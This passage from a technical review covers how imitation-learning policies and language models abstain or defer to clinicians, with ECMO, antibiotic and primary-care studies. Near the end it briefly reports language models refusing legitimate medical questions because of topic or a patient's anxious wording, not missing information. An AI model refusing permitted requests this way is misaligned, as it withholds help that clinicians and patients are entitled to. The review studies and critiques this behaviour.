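The bound comes from a worst case in which the policy makes one mistake, enters situations that no demonstrator visited, and then errs at every remaining step. The chance that the first mistake happens at a given step averages at most ε, and each first mistake can lead to at most T mistakes in total, so summing over T steps gives T × ε × T, or εT². For 215 hourly decisions and an error rate of 0.1%, the bound is about 46 expected mistakes, compared with about 0.2 if mistakes had no lasting effect.

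How close a real system comes to the worst case depends on whether it can recover. If the policy gets back to familiar situations within a few steps, the number of mistakes grows only in proportion to T. DAgger, a training method from 2011, aims to teach the policy to recover this way. As Osa and colleagues describe it, the developer runs the partly trained policy, has the demonstrator supply the right action for each situation the policy reaches, adds these examples to the training data and trains again. The policy then learns from the recoveries missing from Pomerleau's driving examples. A hospital could not easily do the same, because it would have to let a partly trained policy treat patients to find out where its mistakes lead.

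Abstention can stop a chain of errors if confidence drops after a mistake and the system defers to a clinician, who can bring the patient back to a condition the records cover. But if the fallback is a no-op, repeated abstention can start a chain of errors by letting a deteriorating child reach conditions missing from the records, even though the system has not executed any wrong action.

### How much more likely a bad event can become

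Deferring to the demonstrator allows a different kind of guarantee, which limits how much more likely an event, such as a stroke during treatment, becomes over a whole episode when the system replaces the demonstrator. This guarantee doesn't require labeling individual actions as right or wrong.

Suppose the system executes its top action only when the demonstrator would take that action with a true probability of at least t. Otherwise the demonstrator chooses. The limit follows in four steps:

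1. The probability of a complete course of treatment is a product. Each step contributes the probability of the action and the probability of the patient's response to it.
2. The patient responds to the action and not to whoever chose it. The response probabilities are therefore the same for the system and the demonstrator, and they cancel when one product is divided by the other.
3. At a deferred step, the demonstrator chooses in both cases, so the ratio of the action probabilities is 1.
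4. At an executed step, the system takes its top action with certainty, and the demonstrator would have taken it with probability t or more. The ratio is at most 1/t.

If the system executes at most K actions, then for any event B,

P(B with the system) ≤ (1/t)ᴷ × P(B with the demonstrator).

The table gives the largest possible increase, (1/t)ᴷ.

| Threshold t | 50 executed actions | 215 executed actions | 860 executed actions |
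|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 13 | 62,000 | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| 0.99 | 1.7 | 8.7 | 5,700 |
| 0.999 | 1.05 | 1.24 | 2.4 |

With t = 0.95 and 50 executed actions, an event that happens to 1 in 10,000 patients under clinicians could happen to at most 13 in 10,000 under the system. With 215 actions, the limit is above 100% and useless. To ensure that no event becomes more than twice as likely, a designer can let the system execute up to 13 actions per episode at t = 0.95, or 692 at t = 0.999.

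The increase can be as large as the formula allows. Suppose clinicians inspect a part of the circuit in a random 5% of hours. A policy that always executes the most probable action never inspects it. Clinicians would make no inspection in 7.7% of 50-hour periods, while the policy would make none in any of them, which is 13 times as often. A policy that picked each action as often as the demonstrator does would avoid this increase, but it would also reproduce the demonstrator's occasional slips.

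The formula uses the demonstrator's true probabilities, but an imitation policy has only estimates of them. If the true probability is 0.80 whenever the policy estimates 0.95, the limit over 50 actions rises from 13 to about 70,000. Executing a single action that the demonstrator would take one time in a thousand multiplies the limit by 1,000. A policy can be well calibrated on average and still take such an action, so good average calibration is not enough for this guarantee.

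A no-op fallback also weakens the guarantee. When the system holds the settings, the factor for that step is 1 divided by the demonstrator's probability of doing nothing there. The factor is 1.02 for a stable patient whose settings clinicians would leave unchanged 98% of the time, but 100 for a deteriorating patient whose settings they would leave unchanged 1% of the time. Two holds of the second kind give a factor of 10,000. If clinicians would always intervene in that situation, no limit exists, and the system can cause events that would never have happened under the demonstrator.

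### Asking when plausible demonstrators disagree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that needs no direct access to the true probabilities. Earlier formal work had assumed that the environment restarts after each episode. They wanted a guarantee for a learner that gets only one continuous run. Their example is a driver who cannot start again in a new car after a crash.

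The imitator starts with a list of candidate models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule whenever the demonstrator acts. At each step, it does the following:

1. It ranks the models by their current weight. It keeps each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. A smaller α keeps more models.
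2. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives.
3. It executes each action with that lowest probability. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability it asks the demonstrator to act.

Suppose two models remain. One gives "increase", "same" and "decrease" probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the other gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The lowest probabilities for each action are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to 0.8, so the imitator asks for help the remaining 20% of the time. If one model strongly favored "increase" and the other "decrease", the imitator would nearly always ask.

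This rule distinguishes a demonstrator whose choices vary from one the imitator does not yet understand. In the earlier example of two equally good doses, the policy abstained for every such patient because its top probability was below the 0.80 threshold. Under this rule, the imitator has no reason to ask for help if all the kept models agree that clinicians give each dose 48% of the time.

As long as the true demonstrator is among the kept models, the imitator never chooses an action without asking with higher probability than the demonstrator would. If it asks with probability θ, the total probability of any action is therefore at most (1 + θ) times the demonstrator's. This factor approaches 1 as the models come to agree. Under the threshold rule, the factor can be as high as 1/t at every executed step, however much the policy has learned.

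Cohen and colleagues proved five main results. In the formulas, w is the prior weight of the true demonstrator and |A| is the number of possible actions.

1. The expected sum of θ³ over an unlimited run is at most |A| × (24/w + 12) / α³. The imitator may go on asking forever, but less and less often.
2. The true demonstrator stays among the kept models throughout with a probability of at least 1 − α/w.
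3. When it does, the probabilities with which the imitator chooses its own actions converge to the demonstrator's.
4. The difference between the histories produced by the imitator and by the demonstrator, measured as Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows at most in proportion to t²ᐟ³ over t steps. The difference per step therefore shrinks to zero.
5. An event that is unlikely enough under the demonstrator is also unlikely under the imitator.

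The last two results also require that the environment and the demonstrator respond in the same way whoever chose the earlier actions.

These long-run results give limits that are far too large to be useful in a hospital. With three actions, w = 1% and α = 0.01%, the second result gives a 99% chance of keeping the true demonstrator. The first limits the sum of θ³ to about 7 × 10¹⁵, which would allow a request every hour for 800 billion years. With the same values, the limit on the probability of a bad event over 215 hours is below 100% only if the event's probability under the demonstrator is less than about 1 in 10^3,000,000.

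In a toy experiment, the imitator did much better than the formulas guarantee. The demonstrator recommends restaurants to three clients of a travel agency by setting four yes-or-no features. Each feature has a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1 for each client, which gives 531,441 candidate models. A client quits once the recommendations clearly don't match the mix that client prefers. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client quit. Only three eighths of the steps called for a recommendation, so it asked for help in about 4% of those steps.

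The toy demonstrator was one of the candidate models by construction, and the proofs also assume that the demonstrator is among the candidates. Cohen and colleagues concede that this assumption is unrealistic in many settings. If clinicians respond to a child's skin color but the records omit it, every candidate model omits it too, and with enough data the models may agree on the wrong probabilities. The imitator would then stop asking for help in the cases where it should ask. The designer also has to set α well below w without knowing w.

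### Learning from a mentor when mistakes are permanent

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, dropped the Bayesian models and asked how much help any learner needs. At each step, the learner either acts or asks a mentor, who has the demonstrator's role. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities is the chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run. The learner never observes these probabilities. Its regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run minus its own.

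The paper's first theorem shows that if a learner asks for help in a share of steps that shrinks toward zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1 as the run gets longer. In that worst case, the learner almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

The proof uses many small, unrelated risks. Suppose each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other has a risk of at most 1 in 20,000, but the safe action varies between sections without any pattern. Over a million steps, a learner that asks for help 1,000 times gets information about at most a tenth of the sections. In the other sections it guesses, and about half its guesses are wrong. The average risk of a wrong guess is 1 in 40,000, so the learner's chance of getting through all million steps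 safely is about 1 in 77,000.

The positive results require two kinds of regularity. First, the mentor's policy must come from a known family that is simple enough to learn, as measured by its VC or Littlestone dimension. The VC version also needs situations that aren't too concentrated in any one region. Second, similar situations must call for similar actions, which Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. If the mentor chose an action in situation x′, taking it in situation x changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between x and x′.

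The algorithm works as follows:

1. It keeps a weight for each candidate policy. At random steps it asks the mentor, and it lowers the weight of the policies that would have chosen differently.
2. In each new situation, it usually draws a policy according to the weights and takes its proposed action.
3. It looks for the nearest earlier situation in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that same action.
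4. If that situation is farther away than a set distance, it asks for help. Otherwise it acts.

Learning the weights limits how many mistakes the algorithm makes, and the distance check limits the harm of each. With suitable settings, both the regret over the whole run and the share of steps on which the algorithm asks for help approach zero as the planned run gets longer. The check compares the situation and the action together, so the algorithm asks for help with an unusual proposed action even in a familiar situation.

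Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended this to tasks where the learner must also earn rewards and its actions can have permanent effects. They measured regret by comparing the mentor and the learner, each run separately from the same starting point. Some earlier definitions compared them only in the situations the learner had reached, so a learner that had done irreparable damage could count as successful if none of its later actions mattered. Measuring an ECMO policy's agreement with clinicians can similarly miss harm the policy has already done to the patient.

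The proof has three parts. The first converts a learner that sees the mentor's choice at every step into one that sees it only at random steps. The second adds the distance check, which makes the learner avoid catastrophe. The third shows that any learner guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in general also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. The average loss per step and the share of steps on which the learner asks for help both go to zero.

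The limits on average regret and on the rate of requests fall extremely slowly when a situation has many features. With n features, the limits on total regret and total requests both grow roughly as T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where T is the number of decisions. For the 48 values in the first ECMO study, that power is 97/98, so cutting the guaranteed rate of requests tenfold would require a run 10⁹⁸ times as long. Plaut and colleagues say in the 2025 paper that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It needs an exact measure of distance between situations, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar ones. They suggest that starting from recorded data, as an imitation policy already does, could greatly reduce the number of requests.

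Both papers' guarantees compare the learner with the mentor, so they mean little if the mentor is unsafe. The 2024 paper advises that it may be better not to build the application if no mentor is almost always safe.

### Taking control and giving it back

Practical methods use simpler signals and offer no such guarantees. In Chernova and Veloso's 2009 method, the demonstrator answers requests and can also correct wrong actions that the policy took with high confidence, since these errors never trigger a request. The system trains on both the answers and the corrections.

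Cohen and colleagues review several successors, including SafeDAgger (2017) and EnsembleDAgger (2019), whose signals were discussed earlier. EnsembleDAgger queries the demonstrator much more often than SafeDAgger, but it executes the policy's own action when that is close enough to the demonstrator's. The policy therefore visits more varied situations, but some of the executed actions differ slightly from the demonstrator's.

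LazyDAgger (2021) applies two thresholds to SafeDAgger's predicted error, because people would rather help for one long stretch than for many short ones. Suppose the system requests help when its predicted error exceeds 0.30, and the prediction wavers between 0.29 and 0.31. With one threshold, control would change hands at every step. With a second threshold of 0.10 for ending the request, the person stays in control until the predicted error falls below 0.10. This reduces the number of handovers but increases the total amount of help. ThriftyDAgger (2021) requests help in situations that are new or risky and sets its thresholds to fit a budget for human help. ConformalDAgger, described earlier, uses the expert's answers to adjust its range of plausible actions.

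*AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) sets separate thresholds for giving up control and taking it back, because a robot needs different evidence for each. The system stores the camera images and movements from the training demonstrations. During a task, it finds stored moments that look like the present one and measures how far the policy's planned movement is from the movements recorded there. It scores each arm separately and uses the worse score.

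While the policy is in control, the system compares it only with stored moments from about the same stage of the task. A similar image from another stage might call for a different movement. While a person is in control, the system searches all stages, since the person may have moved the task forward. It sets its thresholds with six successful demonstrations that it keeps out of training:

- **The policy loses control** if its image match is worse than in 95% of the moments in those demonstrations, or if its planned movement is farther from the stored ones than in 95% of them.
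- **The policy gets control back** only if its image match is better than in the worst 30% of moments and its planned movement is closer than in the worst 30%.

Each decision must hold for two checks in a row. The stricter condition for returning control is consistent with the Rewind-IL result in the previous section, where moving the arm back only until the alarm cleared hardly helped.

The researchers trained policies for seven two-armed tasks and added the operator's corrections to the training data in two rounds. They then tested each policy without help in 25 attempts per task.

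| Training data | Average success | Extra operator time per task |
|---|---|---|
| 30 demonstrations | 30.9% | none |
| Ten more full demonstrations | 56.0% | 466 seconds |
| Two rounds of corrections, operator decides when | 68.6% | 180 seconds |
| Two rounds of corrections, AutoIntervene decides when | 80.0% | 123 seconds |

Letting the operator decide gave slightly better results on two of the seven tasks. The times exclude the minutes an operator spent ready to take over, which would be a large part of the cost in a hospital. The success rates measure how well the corrected policies worked afterward, not how many failures the handovers prevented.

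A separate test measured the handovers. The robot had to open the lid of a box in twenty attempts, and the researchers moved the box by 5 cm in ten of them. AutoIntervene called the operator and gave control back correctly all ten times the box had moved. It never interrupted the ten normal attempts, but with so few, its true rate of needless interruptions could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

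The researchers' version of LazyDAgger caught 40% of the failures, never gave control back, and interrupted 80% of the normal attempts. RND-DAgger, which hands control to the operator in new situations and uses the same threshold to take it back, caught 80% but interrupted 90% of the normal attempts. After the operator handed control back, the novelty score could cross the threshold again and immediately return control to the operator. Requiring a longer period of normal scores only delayed the return.

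Tang and Zhi tested parts of AutoIntervene alone. Without the image comparison, it missed every moved box because the policy's planned movement still looked normal. It caught 90% of the failures without the movement comparison, but sometimes gave control back too early.

In another test, the researchers lowered an object so that it looked much the same but the gripper missed it, and the policy kept trying to grasp it. The full system detected all ten such cases because it tracks the task's expected progress and runs out of stored moments when the robot stays at one stage too long. Without that tracking, it detected only three. A clinical system could likewise check whether repeated small adjustments are having any effect, even if each one looks reasonable by itself.

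### Deferring now or one step later

All of these methods ask whether the policy is in trouble at the moment. By then, the demonstrator may have no good options left. Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, compare the long-term result of deferring now with that of letting the policy act now and deciding again at the next step. Their method, SLTD, defers if

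P(value if the policy acts now < value if the expert acts now − c) > τ.

Here c is the penalty for deferring and τ is a threshold. SLTD calculates the values of deferring and not deferring now by working backward from the last step, assuming that the policy and the expert will keep sharing control under the same rule. To account for uncertainty about how patients respond to treatment, it draws many models of the patient's condition that fit the records. The probability is the fraction of these models in which deferring now is better by more than c. If that is true in 80 of 100 models and τ is 0.5, the system defers.

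In a synthetic test with 15 steps and eight states, one state had a penalty, and in three harmless states the policy tended to choose actions that led toward it. SLTD deferred in those three states. When deferring carried no penalty, a version that looked only at the next reward did not defer until it reached the bad state.

The researchers also tested SLTD on a simulator of type 1 diabetes and on HIV treatment records from 32,960 patients. In the first of two HIV studies, deferring meant following guidelines for second-line therapy. In the second, it meant using a first-line therapy recommended by clinicians. Not all the policies in these tests were learned by imitation. The table gives the average value, where higher is better, with the share of decisions deferred in parentheses. It leaves out the penalty for deferring.

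| Test | Policy alone | Expert alone | SLTD | SLTD, next reward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | −1.8 | 5.5 | 8.0 (51%) | 5.6 (100%) |
| Diabetes simulator | 13.2 | 34.2 | 36.9 (40%) | 36.8 (41%) |
| HIV, first study | 5.8 | 14.1 | 14.8 (34%) | 9.7 (53%) |
| HIV, second study | 3.3 | 5.6 | 8.8 (46%) | 4.6 (34%) |

Looking ahead helped on the synthetic and HIV data but made no clear difference on the diabetes simulator, where the effects of treatment appear quickly. SLTD can do better than the expert alone because the policy makes better choices in some situations, though in the first HIV study the difference from the expert is within the margin of error. The "expert" in the diabetes test was a program. The HIV values are estimates from past records, since nobody treated patients under these rules.

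SLTD depends heavily on its model of the patient. Using a single model instead of many lowered SLTD's value in the first HIV study from 14.8 to 9.3. Assuming that patients' responses stayed the same over time lowered it to 11.0 and raised the share of deferrals from 34% to 63%. The ECMO records cover far fewer patients, so a model fitted to them would leave much more uncertainty about the effect of waiting another hour.

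The method also treats c, the cost of a request, as constant and assumes that the expert acts as soon as the system defers. At a deferral rate of 34%, SLTD's lowest in the table, an ECMO policy that makes 860 decisions per patient would request help about 290 times during one child's treatment. If several patients need attention at once, as many robotaxis did during the San Francisco power cut, c rises and the expert may arrive too late for the comparison to hold.

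## Withheld recommendations in clinical decision support

The robots and treatment policies in the previous section hand over decisions they would otherwise have carried out. A clinical decision-support tool usually only gives advice, so the clinician makes the final decision either way. Abstaining can still change the outcome, because the clinician's choice may depend on whether the tool shows a recommendation, a warning or nothing.

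The fallback loss in Chow's rule therefore depends on what the tool displays. Suppose clinicians working alone choose wrongly in a share h of cases. When the tool gives advice that is right with probability c, they follow it with probability r and otherwise decide alone. When the tool abstains and shows message m, they choose wrongly in a share hₘ. If all wrong choices do equal harm and clinicians follow good and bad advice equally often, advising is at least as good as abstaining when

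r(1 − c) + (1 − r)h ≤ hₘ, which rearranges to c ≥ 1 − h − (hₘ − h)/r.

If the message has no effect on clinicians, hₘ equals h and the threshold is 1 − h, so the tool should advise whenever it is right at least as often as they are. If h is 20%, the threshold is 0.80. Suppose h stays at 20% and clinicians follow half of the advice. If an abstention reassures them and raises their error rate to 30%, the threshold falls to 0.60. If it makes them look again and lowers their error rate to 15%, the threshold rises to 0.90. A designer therefore needs to know how clinicians respond to the display to set the threshold properly.

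### Silence, "no change advised" and "please review"

| Display | What may have happened | Possible misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The tool found no reason for a change, abstained, or lacked the data to run | The tool checked this patient and found no problem |
| "No change advised" | The tool predicted "no change" with high confidence, or used it as a default | The evidence favors the present treatment |
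| "Uncertain, please review" | The tool abstained | The case is unusually difficult, or the message is routine and safe to dismiss |

If a tool shows no message both when it abstains and when it finds no need for a change in treatment, clinicians can't distinguish patients with very different risks. Suppose a tool monitors 1,000 patients. Of the 900 typical ones, 60 need a change in treatment, and the tool flags 57 of them. It abstains on the other 100 patients, who are unusual, and 40 of those need a change. If the tool raises no false alarms, 943 patients get no message. Only 3 of the 843 typical patients in this group need a change (0.4%), compared with 40 of the 100 unusual ones (40%). A clinician who has learned from typical patients that no message almost always means no change is needed will wrongly assume the same about those 40 unusual patients.

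"No change advised" is a recommendation, so it should have to pass a confidence threshold like any other. A tool that also uses it as a default, as the ECMO predictor does with "same", presents missing evidence as evidence for the current treatment.

The message "uncertain, please review" avoids both problems but takes up the clinician's time. It is more useful if it gives the reason, such as a missing kidney test, because the clinician can then order the test. It is less obvious whether the message should also show the action the tool was considering. Bondi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, using wildlife-conservation data and a system that deferred to people when its predictions were unreliable. They varied whether participants were told that the system had deferred and whether they saw its prediction. Telling participants about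 the deferral but hiding the prediction significantly improved their accuracy. A doubtful prediction may sway people even when they know it is doubtful. The participants were not treating patients, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in a hospital.

Clinicians often don't fully follow even specific advice. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) reports a cluster-randomized trial (randomized by group, not by patient) of a language model that raised a red alert when a clinician's notes seemed wrong or harmful. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the model's red-alert outputs and rated 91.8% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these encounters, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinicians' decisions justified in only 28.4%.

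The trial found no evidence that its arms differed in correct antibiotic use or in the diagnosis of hypertension. The estimates are imprecise, since the odds ratio for correct antibiotic use could plausibly be from 0.48 to 1.55. The alerts in the trial had specific content. A message that only prompts a review gives the clinician less to act on, so it may have less effect.

### Imitating primary-care clinicians

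Streiffer, Press and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults*, trained an imitation policy on a much larger scale than the ECMO group. Their data cover 707,598 visits by 63,176 patients aged 65 or older at Penn Medicine, a US health system. For each visit, a neural network estimates the probability that a clinician would record each of 669 diagnoses and place each of 1,000 orders, such as blood tests, scans and referrals. They trained it on visits up to June 2021 and tested it on visits from July 2022 to June 2023.

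The network predicted diagnoses much better than orders. Its average c-statistic (AUROC), with more weight on common items, was 0.995 for diagnoses and 0.812 for orders. With equal weight on every item, the averages were 0.896 and 0.786.

The high figure for diagnoses partly reflects what the charts already contained. When the researchers removed earlier diagnoses from the inputs, the equally weighted c-statistic fell from 0.896 to 0.651. It is easy to repeat a hypertension diagnosis that has been in the chart for years, but a tool meant to prevent missed diagnoses has the harder task of finding conditions that nobody has recorded. Streiffer and colleagues name delirium, heart failure and depression as conditions that clinicians often miss in older adults, and acknowledge that an imitation policy may miss them too. The policy could then have high confidence in leaving out a diagnosis that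 the patient should have received.

A tool built on this network could list every item whose probability passes a threshold. The researchers report results at a threshold of 0.25. When the network gave a common blood panel at least that probability, clinicians ordered the panel 51.1% of the time. For a high-dose flu vaccine, the share was 20.3%, and the c-statistic was 0.567, close to chance. Clinicians ordered this vaccine in 9% of all test visits. Its absence from the list would therefore be almost no evidence about whether a patient was due for it, but a busy clinician might assume the tool had checked.

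Streiffer and colleagues ran a randomized, blinded comparison to find out whether clinicians would agree with the policy. Ten primary-care clinicians reviewed the charts of 799 test visits. For each visit, they saw one list of diagnoses and orders without knowing whether it came from the general policy, a version adapted to respected diagnosticians, or the treating clinician's actual decisions. They marked every item they disagreed with and added any they thought were missing. The researchers had decided in advance to treat two sources as equivalent if their average disagreements per visit differed by less than one.

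| Source of the list | Median disagreements on diagnoses | Median disagreements on orders |
|---|---|---|
| General policy | 1 | 1 |
| Policy adapted to respected diagnosticians | 1 | 2 |
| Treating clinician | 1 | 0 |

For diagnoses, the general policy averaged 0.31 more disagreements per visit than the treating clinicians (90% interval 0.09 to 0.53). This is within the margin of one, but the interval excludes zero, so the policy's lists were slightly worse. The margin is also generous, since the typical list has four diagnoses. For orders, the policy averaged 1.3 more disagreements, which is outside the margin. Some of these may be harmless, because clinicians can choose between equivalent laboratory tests.

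Blinded review is better evidence than predictive accuracy because reviewers judge whether a recommendation is acceptable, even if the treating clinician chose something else. But it still measures agreement among clinicians, who may share a mistaken habit. The study also did not test abstention, and the reviewers were not treating the patients.

The version adapted to respected diagnosticians shows how changing the demonstrators can alter a threshold's effect. The researchers asked clinicians whose diagnostic skill they admired, picked 25 of those named, and trained the general policy further on their visits. Reviewers did not rate the adapted version significantly differently, but its calibration was worse. For diagnoses, its calibration slope was 1.9, and a slope above 1 means that stated probabilities are too moderate. The calibration plots also show that diagnoses with predicted probabilities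 above 0.40 occurred more often than predicted. These figures indicate underconfidence, although the paper describes this version as more overconfident. A high threshold would therefore withhold some diagnoses that deserved to be on the list.

### Advising only where doctors tend to go wrong

A tool can also abstain because the doctor is likely to do well without it. Boominathan, Oberst and colleagues (2020) studied this with antibiotics for urinary tract infections in *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes*. Their policy learned from outcomes instead of imitating doctors. They used data from 15,806 urine specimens, collected at two Boston hospitals and tested for resistance to the same four antibiotics. Laboratory results take days, so doctors had prescribed without them. The results later showed whether each drug would have worked, including the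 three the patient had not received.

The policy aimed to choose a drug that would work and to avoid broad-spectrum drugs, whose overuse spreads resistance. The weights in the deferral experiment gave 1 point to a narrow-spectrum drug that worked, 0.92 to a broad-spectrum drug that worked, 0.08 to a narrow-spectrum drug that failed, and 0 to a broad-spectrum drug that failed. Deferring received the score of the doctor's actual prescription plus a bonus λ between 0 and 0.10.

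The policy should prescribe only if its expected gain over the doctor's choice is more than λ. If both drugs are expected to work, replacing a broad-spectrum drug with a narrow-spectrum one gains 0.08, so the policy should prescribe when λ is 0.05 and defer when λ is 0.10. The researchers wanted few interventions because doctors who see too many computer alerts begin to ignore them.

The researchers tested the policy on 3,941 specimens collected after the training period. The table compares the policy with the doctors on the cases it kept. The last two columns show the total effect, calculated from the published rates.

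| Share deferred | Reduction in ineffective prescriptions | Reduction in broad-spectrum use | Ineffective prescriptions avoided | Broad-spectrum prescriptions avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 2.0 points | 20 points | about 43 | about 430 |
| 85% | 3.1 points | 29 points | about 18 | about 170 |

As deferral rose, the policy's advantage on the remaining cases grew, so it was selecting the cases where doctors did worst. But the total benefit fell by more than half because the policy gave advice on far fewer patients. Whether the higher deferral rate is worthwhile depends on how much more attention doctors pay to rarer advice. The study provides no evidence on this, because it assumes that doctors would always accept the policy's choice when it prescribed and would prescribe exactly as before when it deferred.

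The tool can judge more precisely whether to step in if it sees the clinician's choice first. In *Online Decision Mediation* (2023), Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar describe an assistant that reviews a junior clinician's decision. It can accept the decision, propose another, or ask a senior expert. The simplest version compares three expected losses:

- **Accept:** 1 minus the probability that the expert would make the clinician's choice.
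- **Intervene:** 1 minus the probability of the assistant's own best choice, plus a cost for interrupting.
- **Ask:** a fixed cost for the expert's time.

Suppose intervening adds 0.10 to the expected loss and asking has a loss of 0.30. The assistant assigns probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05 to "cognitively normal", "mildly impaired" and "at risk of dementia". If the clinician chose "normal", accepting has the lowest expected loss, 0.15, so the assistant should accept. If the clinician chose "mildly impaired", the expected loss is 0.90 for accepting, 0.30 for asking and 0.25 for intervening, so the assistant proposes "normal". If the probabilities were instead 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10 and the clinician chose "normal", accepting would have an expected loss of 0.45, so the assistant should ask.

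When such an assistant stays silent, it has compared its own answer with the clinician's decision and was not uncertain enough to consult an expert. The assistant can still be wrong, and it learns the right answer only when it asks. Jarrett and colleagues point out that the simple version can become confident in a mistake, stop asking, and repeat it. They propose a method that also asks when the answer would improve its later decisions, and report consistent gains over the alternatives on several datasets. Their formulation assumes the expert is always right, and a hospital would need someone available to fill that role.

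### Language models that answer medical questions

A large language model begins as an imitation policy. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of human-written text, using the same loss as behavior cloning. They then tune it further, often with people's ratings of its answers. After this tuning, its word probabilities no longer estimate what a human author would write, which makes them harder to interpret as confidence.

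*When silence is safer*, a review of abstention by language models in healthcare, explains why the models need an option not to answer. They are designed to produce an answer, so they tend to respond even when information is incomplete or refusing would be more appropriate.

*Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (2023) had the model Flan-PaLM answer each question 41 times and used the number of matching answers as the confidence score. When the system withheld the least consistent 45% of its answers, accuracy on MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams, reached 82.5%. The score was informative because answers agreed more often when they were right, but more than one in six of the answers the system did give was still wrong.

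In that experiment, a rule outside the model decided when to abstain. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models themselves choose to abstain when they should. Its benchmark, MedAbstain, uses multiple-choice questions from MedQA and AMBOSS, a collection of clinical reasoning questions. Each question has four versions: the original, one with an added option to abstain, one without details needed for the answer, and one with both changes. The study measured uncertainty by the size of conformal prediction sets, calibrated on 30% of the questions to include the right answer 90% of the time.

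If a model can detect missing information, its uncertainty should rise sharply when key details are removed. In general, adding an option to abstain raised uncertainty more than removing those details did. Part of the option's effect may be mechanical, since an extra answer allows larger prediction sets. Models generally abstained most when the details were missing and the option was available, which is the right direction. Larger models, example questions and step-by-step reasoning brought little improvement. Machcha and colleagues note exceptions, including GPT-4.1, for which the option did not always raise uncertainty. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4.1 and may behave differently.

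In *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) made abstaining the only right response to each question by removing the correct answer from the options. They added the option "I abstain" and told the models that the decision was critical to safety. The models rarely abstained, even when the researchers hid the question. Exam-style questions may encourage guessing because their options normally include a correct answer, but a model that picks a diagnosis without seeing the question can't be relied on to notice a missing laboratory result.

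Telling a model that errors are heavily penalized may not help either. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses W points and abstaining earns nothing, Chow's rule gives a confidence threshold of W / (1 + W), which is 0.50 when W is 1 and 0.90 when W is 9. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) varied the penalty in this way for several leading models. The models adjusted neither their stated confidence nor their decisions about whether to answer. On this evidence, a hospital should set the threshold with a separate rule outside the model rather than rely on instructions in the prompt.

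A rule for withholding recommendations must use a better score than the model's stated confidence. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, models explained radiology reports to patients, and most safety-critical errors came with high stated confidence. A threshold on that confidence would have let many of them through. *Performance of Large Language Models in Numerical Versus Semantic Medical Knowledge* found no significant correlation across medical disciplines between how often a model chose to answer and how accurate it was.

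Training may help models recognize when to withhold a diagnosis. *The value of doubt* (Sui, Rosen et al., 2026) describes ConfiDx, a language model that other researchers trained to recognize cases with too little clinical data for a definite diagnosis. Explaining what data is missing would make its abstentions more useful than a bare "I don't know", because the clinician would know what to look for.

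### Refusing a dangerous request

Language models may decline to answer because the question is ambiguous or impossible to answer, because they lack the knowledge, or because the answer would be dangerous to give. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of abstention methods, considers these reasons separately under the question, the model and human values.

If someone asks for a lethal dose of a drug in order to harm another person, the model should refuse even if it is certain of the number. If a nurse asks for a child's dose and leaves out the child's weight, the request is legitimate, and the model should ask for the weight because it can't be confident in a dose without it. Only the second decision depends on confidence, so training a model to refuse dangerous requests more often doesn't make it better at recognizing missing information.

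An abstention rate is misleading if it combines refusals triggered by a topic with refusals due to missing information. Suppose a model declines 200 of 1,000 questions, 150 because they mention overdoses and 50 because information is missing. Its abstention rate is 20%, but only the 50 refusals for missing information, 5% of all questions, show any response to uncertainty. Some of the other 150 questions may also come from clinicians who are treating an overdose and need an answer quickly.

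Wording can trigger abstention too. *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* asked models to convert terms such as "likely" into numbers. The models often declined, especially when the patient sounded anxious or the condition was severe. A patient's anxiety doesn't change what a probability term means, so the models weren't abstaining because they lacked knowledge.

Disclaimers and advice to see a doctor are weaker forms of abstention, because the model still answers. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* found that models adjust their disclaimers and referrals to the urgency of the question, although the models differ. The study does not establish whether this protects patients. Cautious referrals may prevent dangerous self-treatment, but they can also send people to a doctor unnecessarily.

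### What past records can't show about abstention

Hospital records show only what clinicians did without the tool, so a retrospective study can't measure how they would have responded to an abstention. Suppose a tool would have abstained on 100 past cases, and clinicians chose wrongly in 20 of them. The study would count 20 errors whether the tool was designed to display nothing or to request a review. With the error rates from the start of this section, the true number would be 30 if the blank display reassured clinicians and 15 if the request made them look again.

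More treatment records would not solve this problem, because the weighting method described earlier requires every option to have had some chance of being used. No clinician in the records saw the message "uncertain, please review", so its probability is zero and there are no outcomes to weight. The antibiotic study had unusually complete data, with the result of every drug for every patient, but they could not show how a doctor would respond to a deferral.

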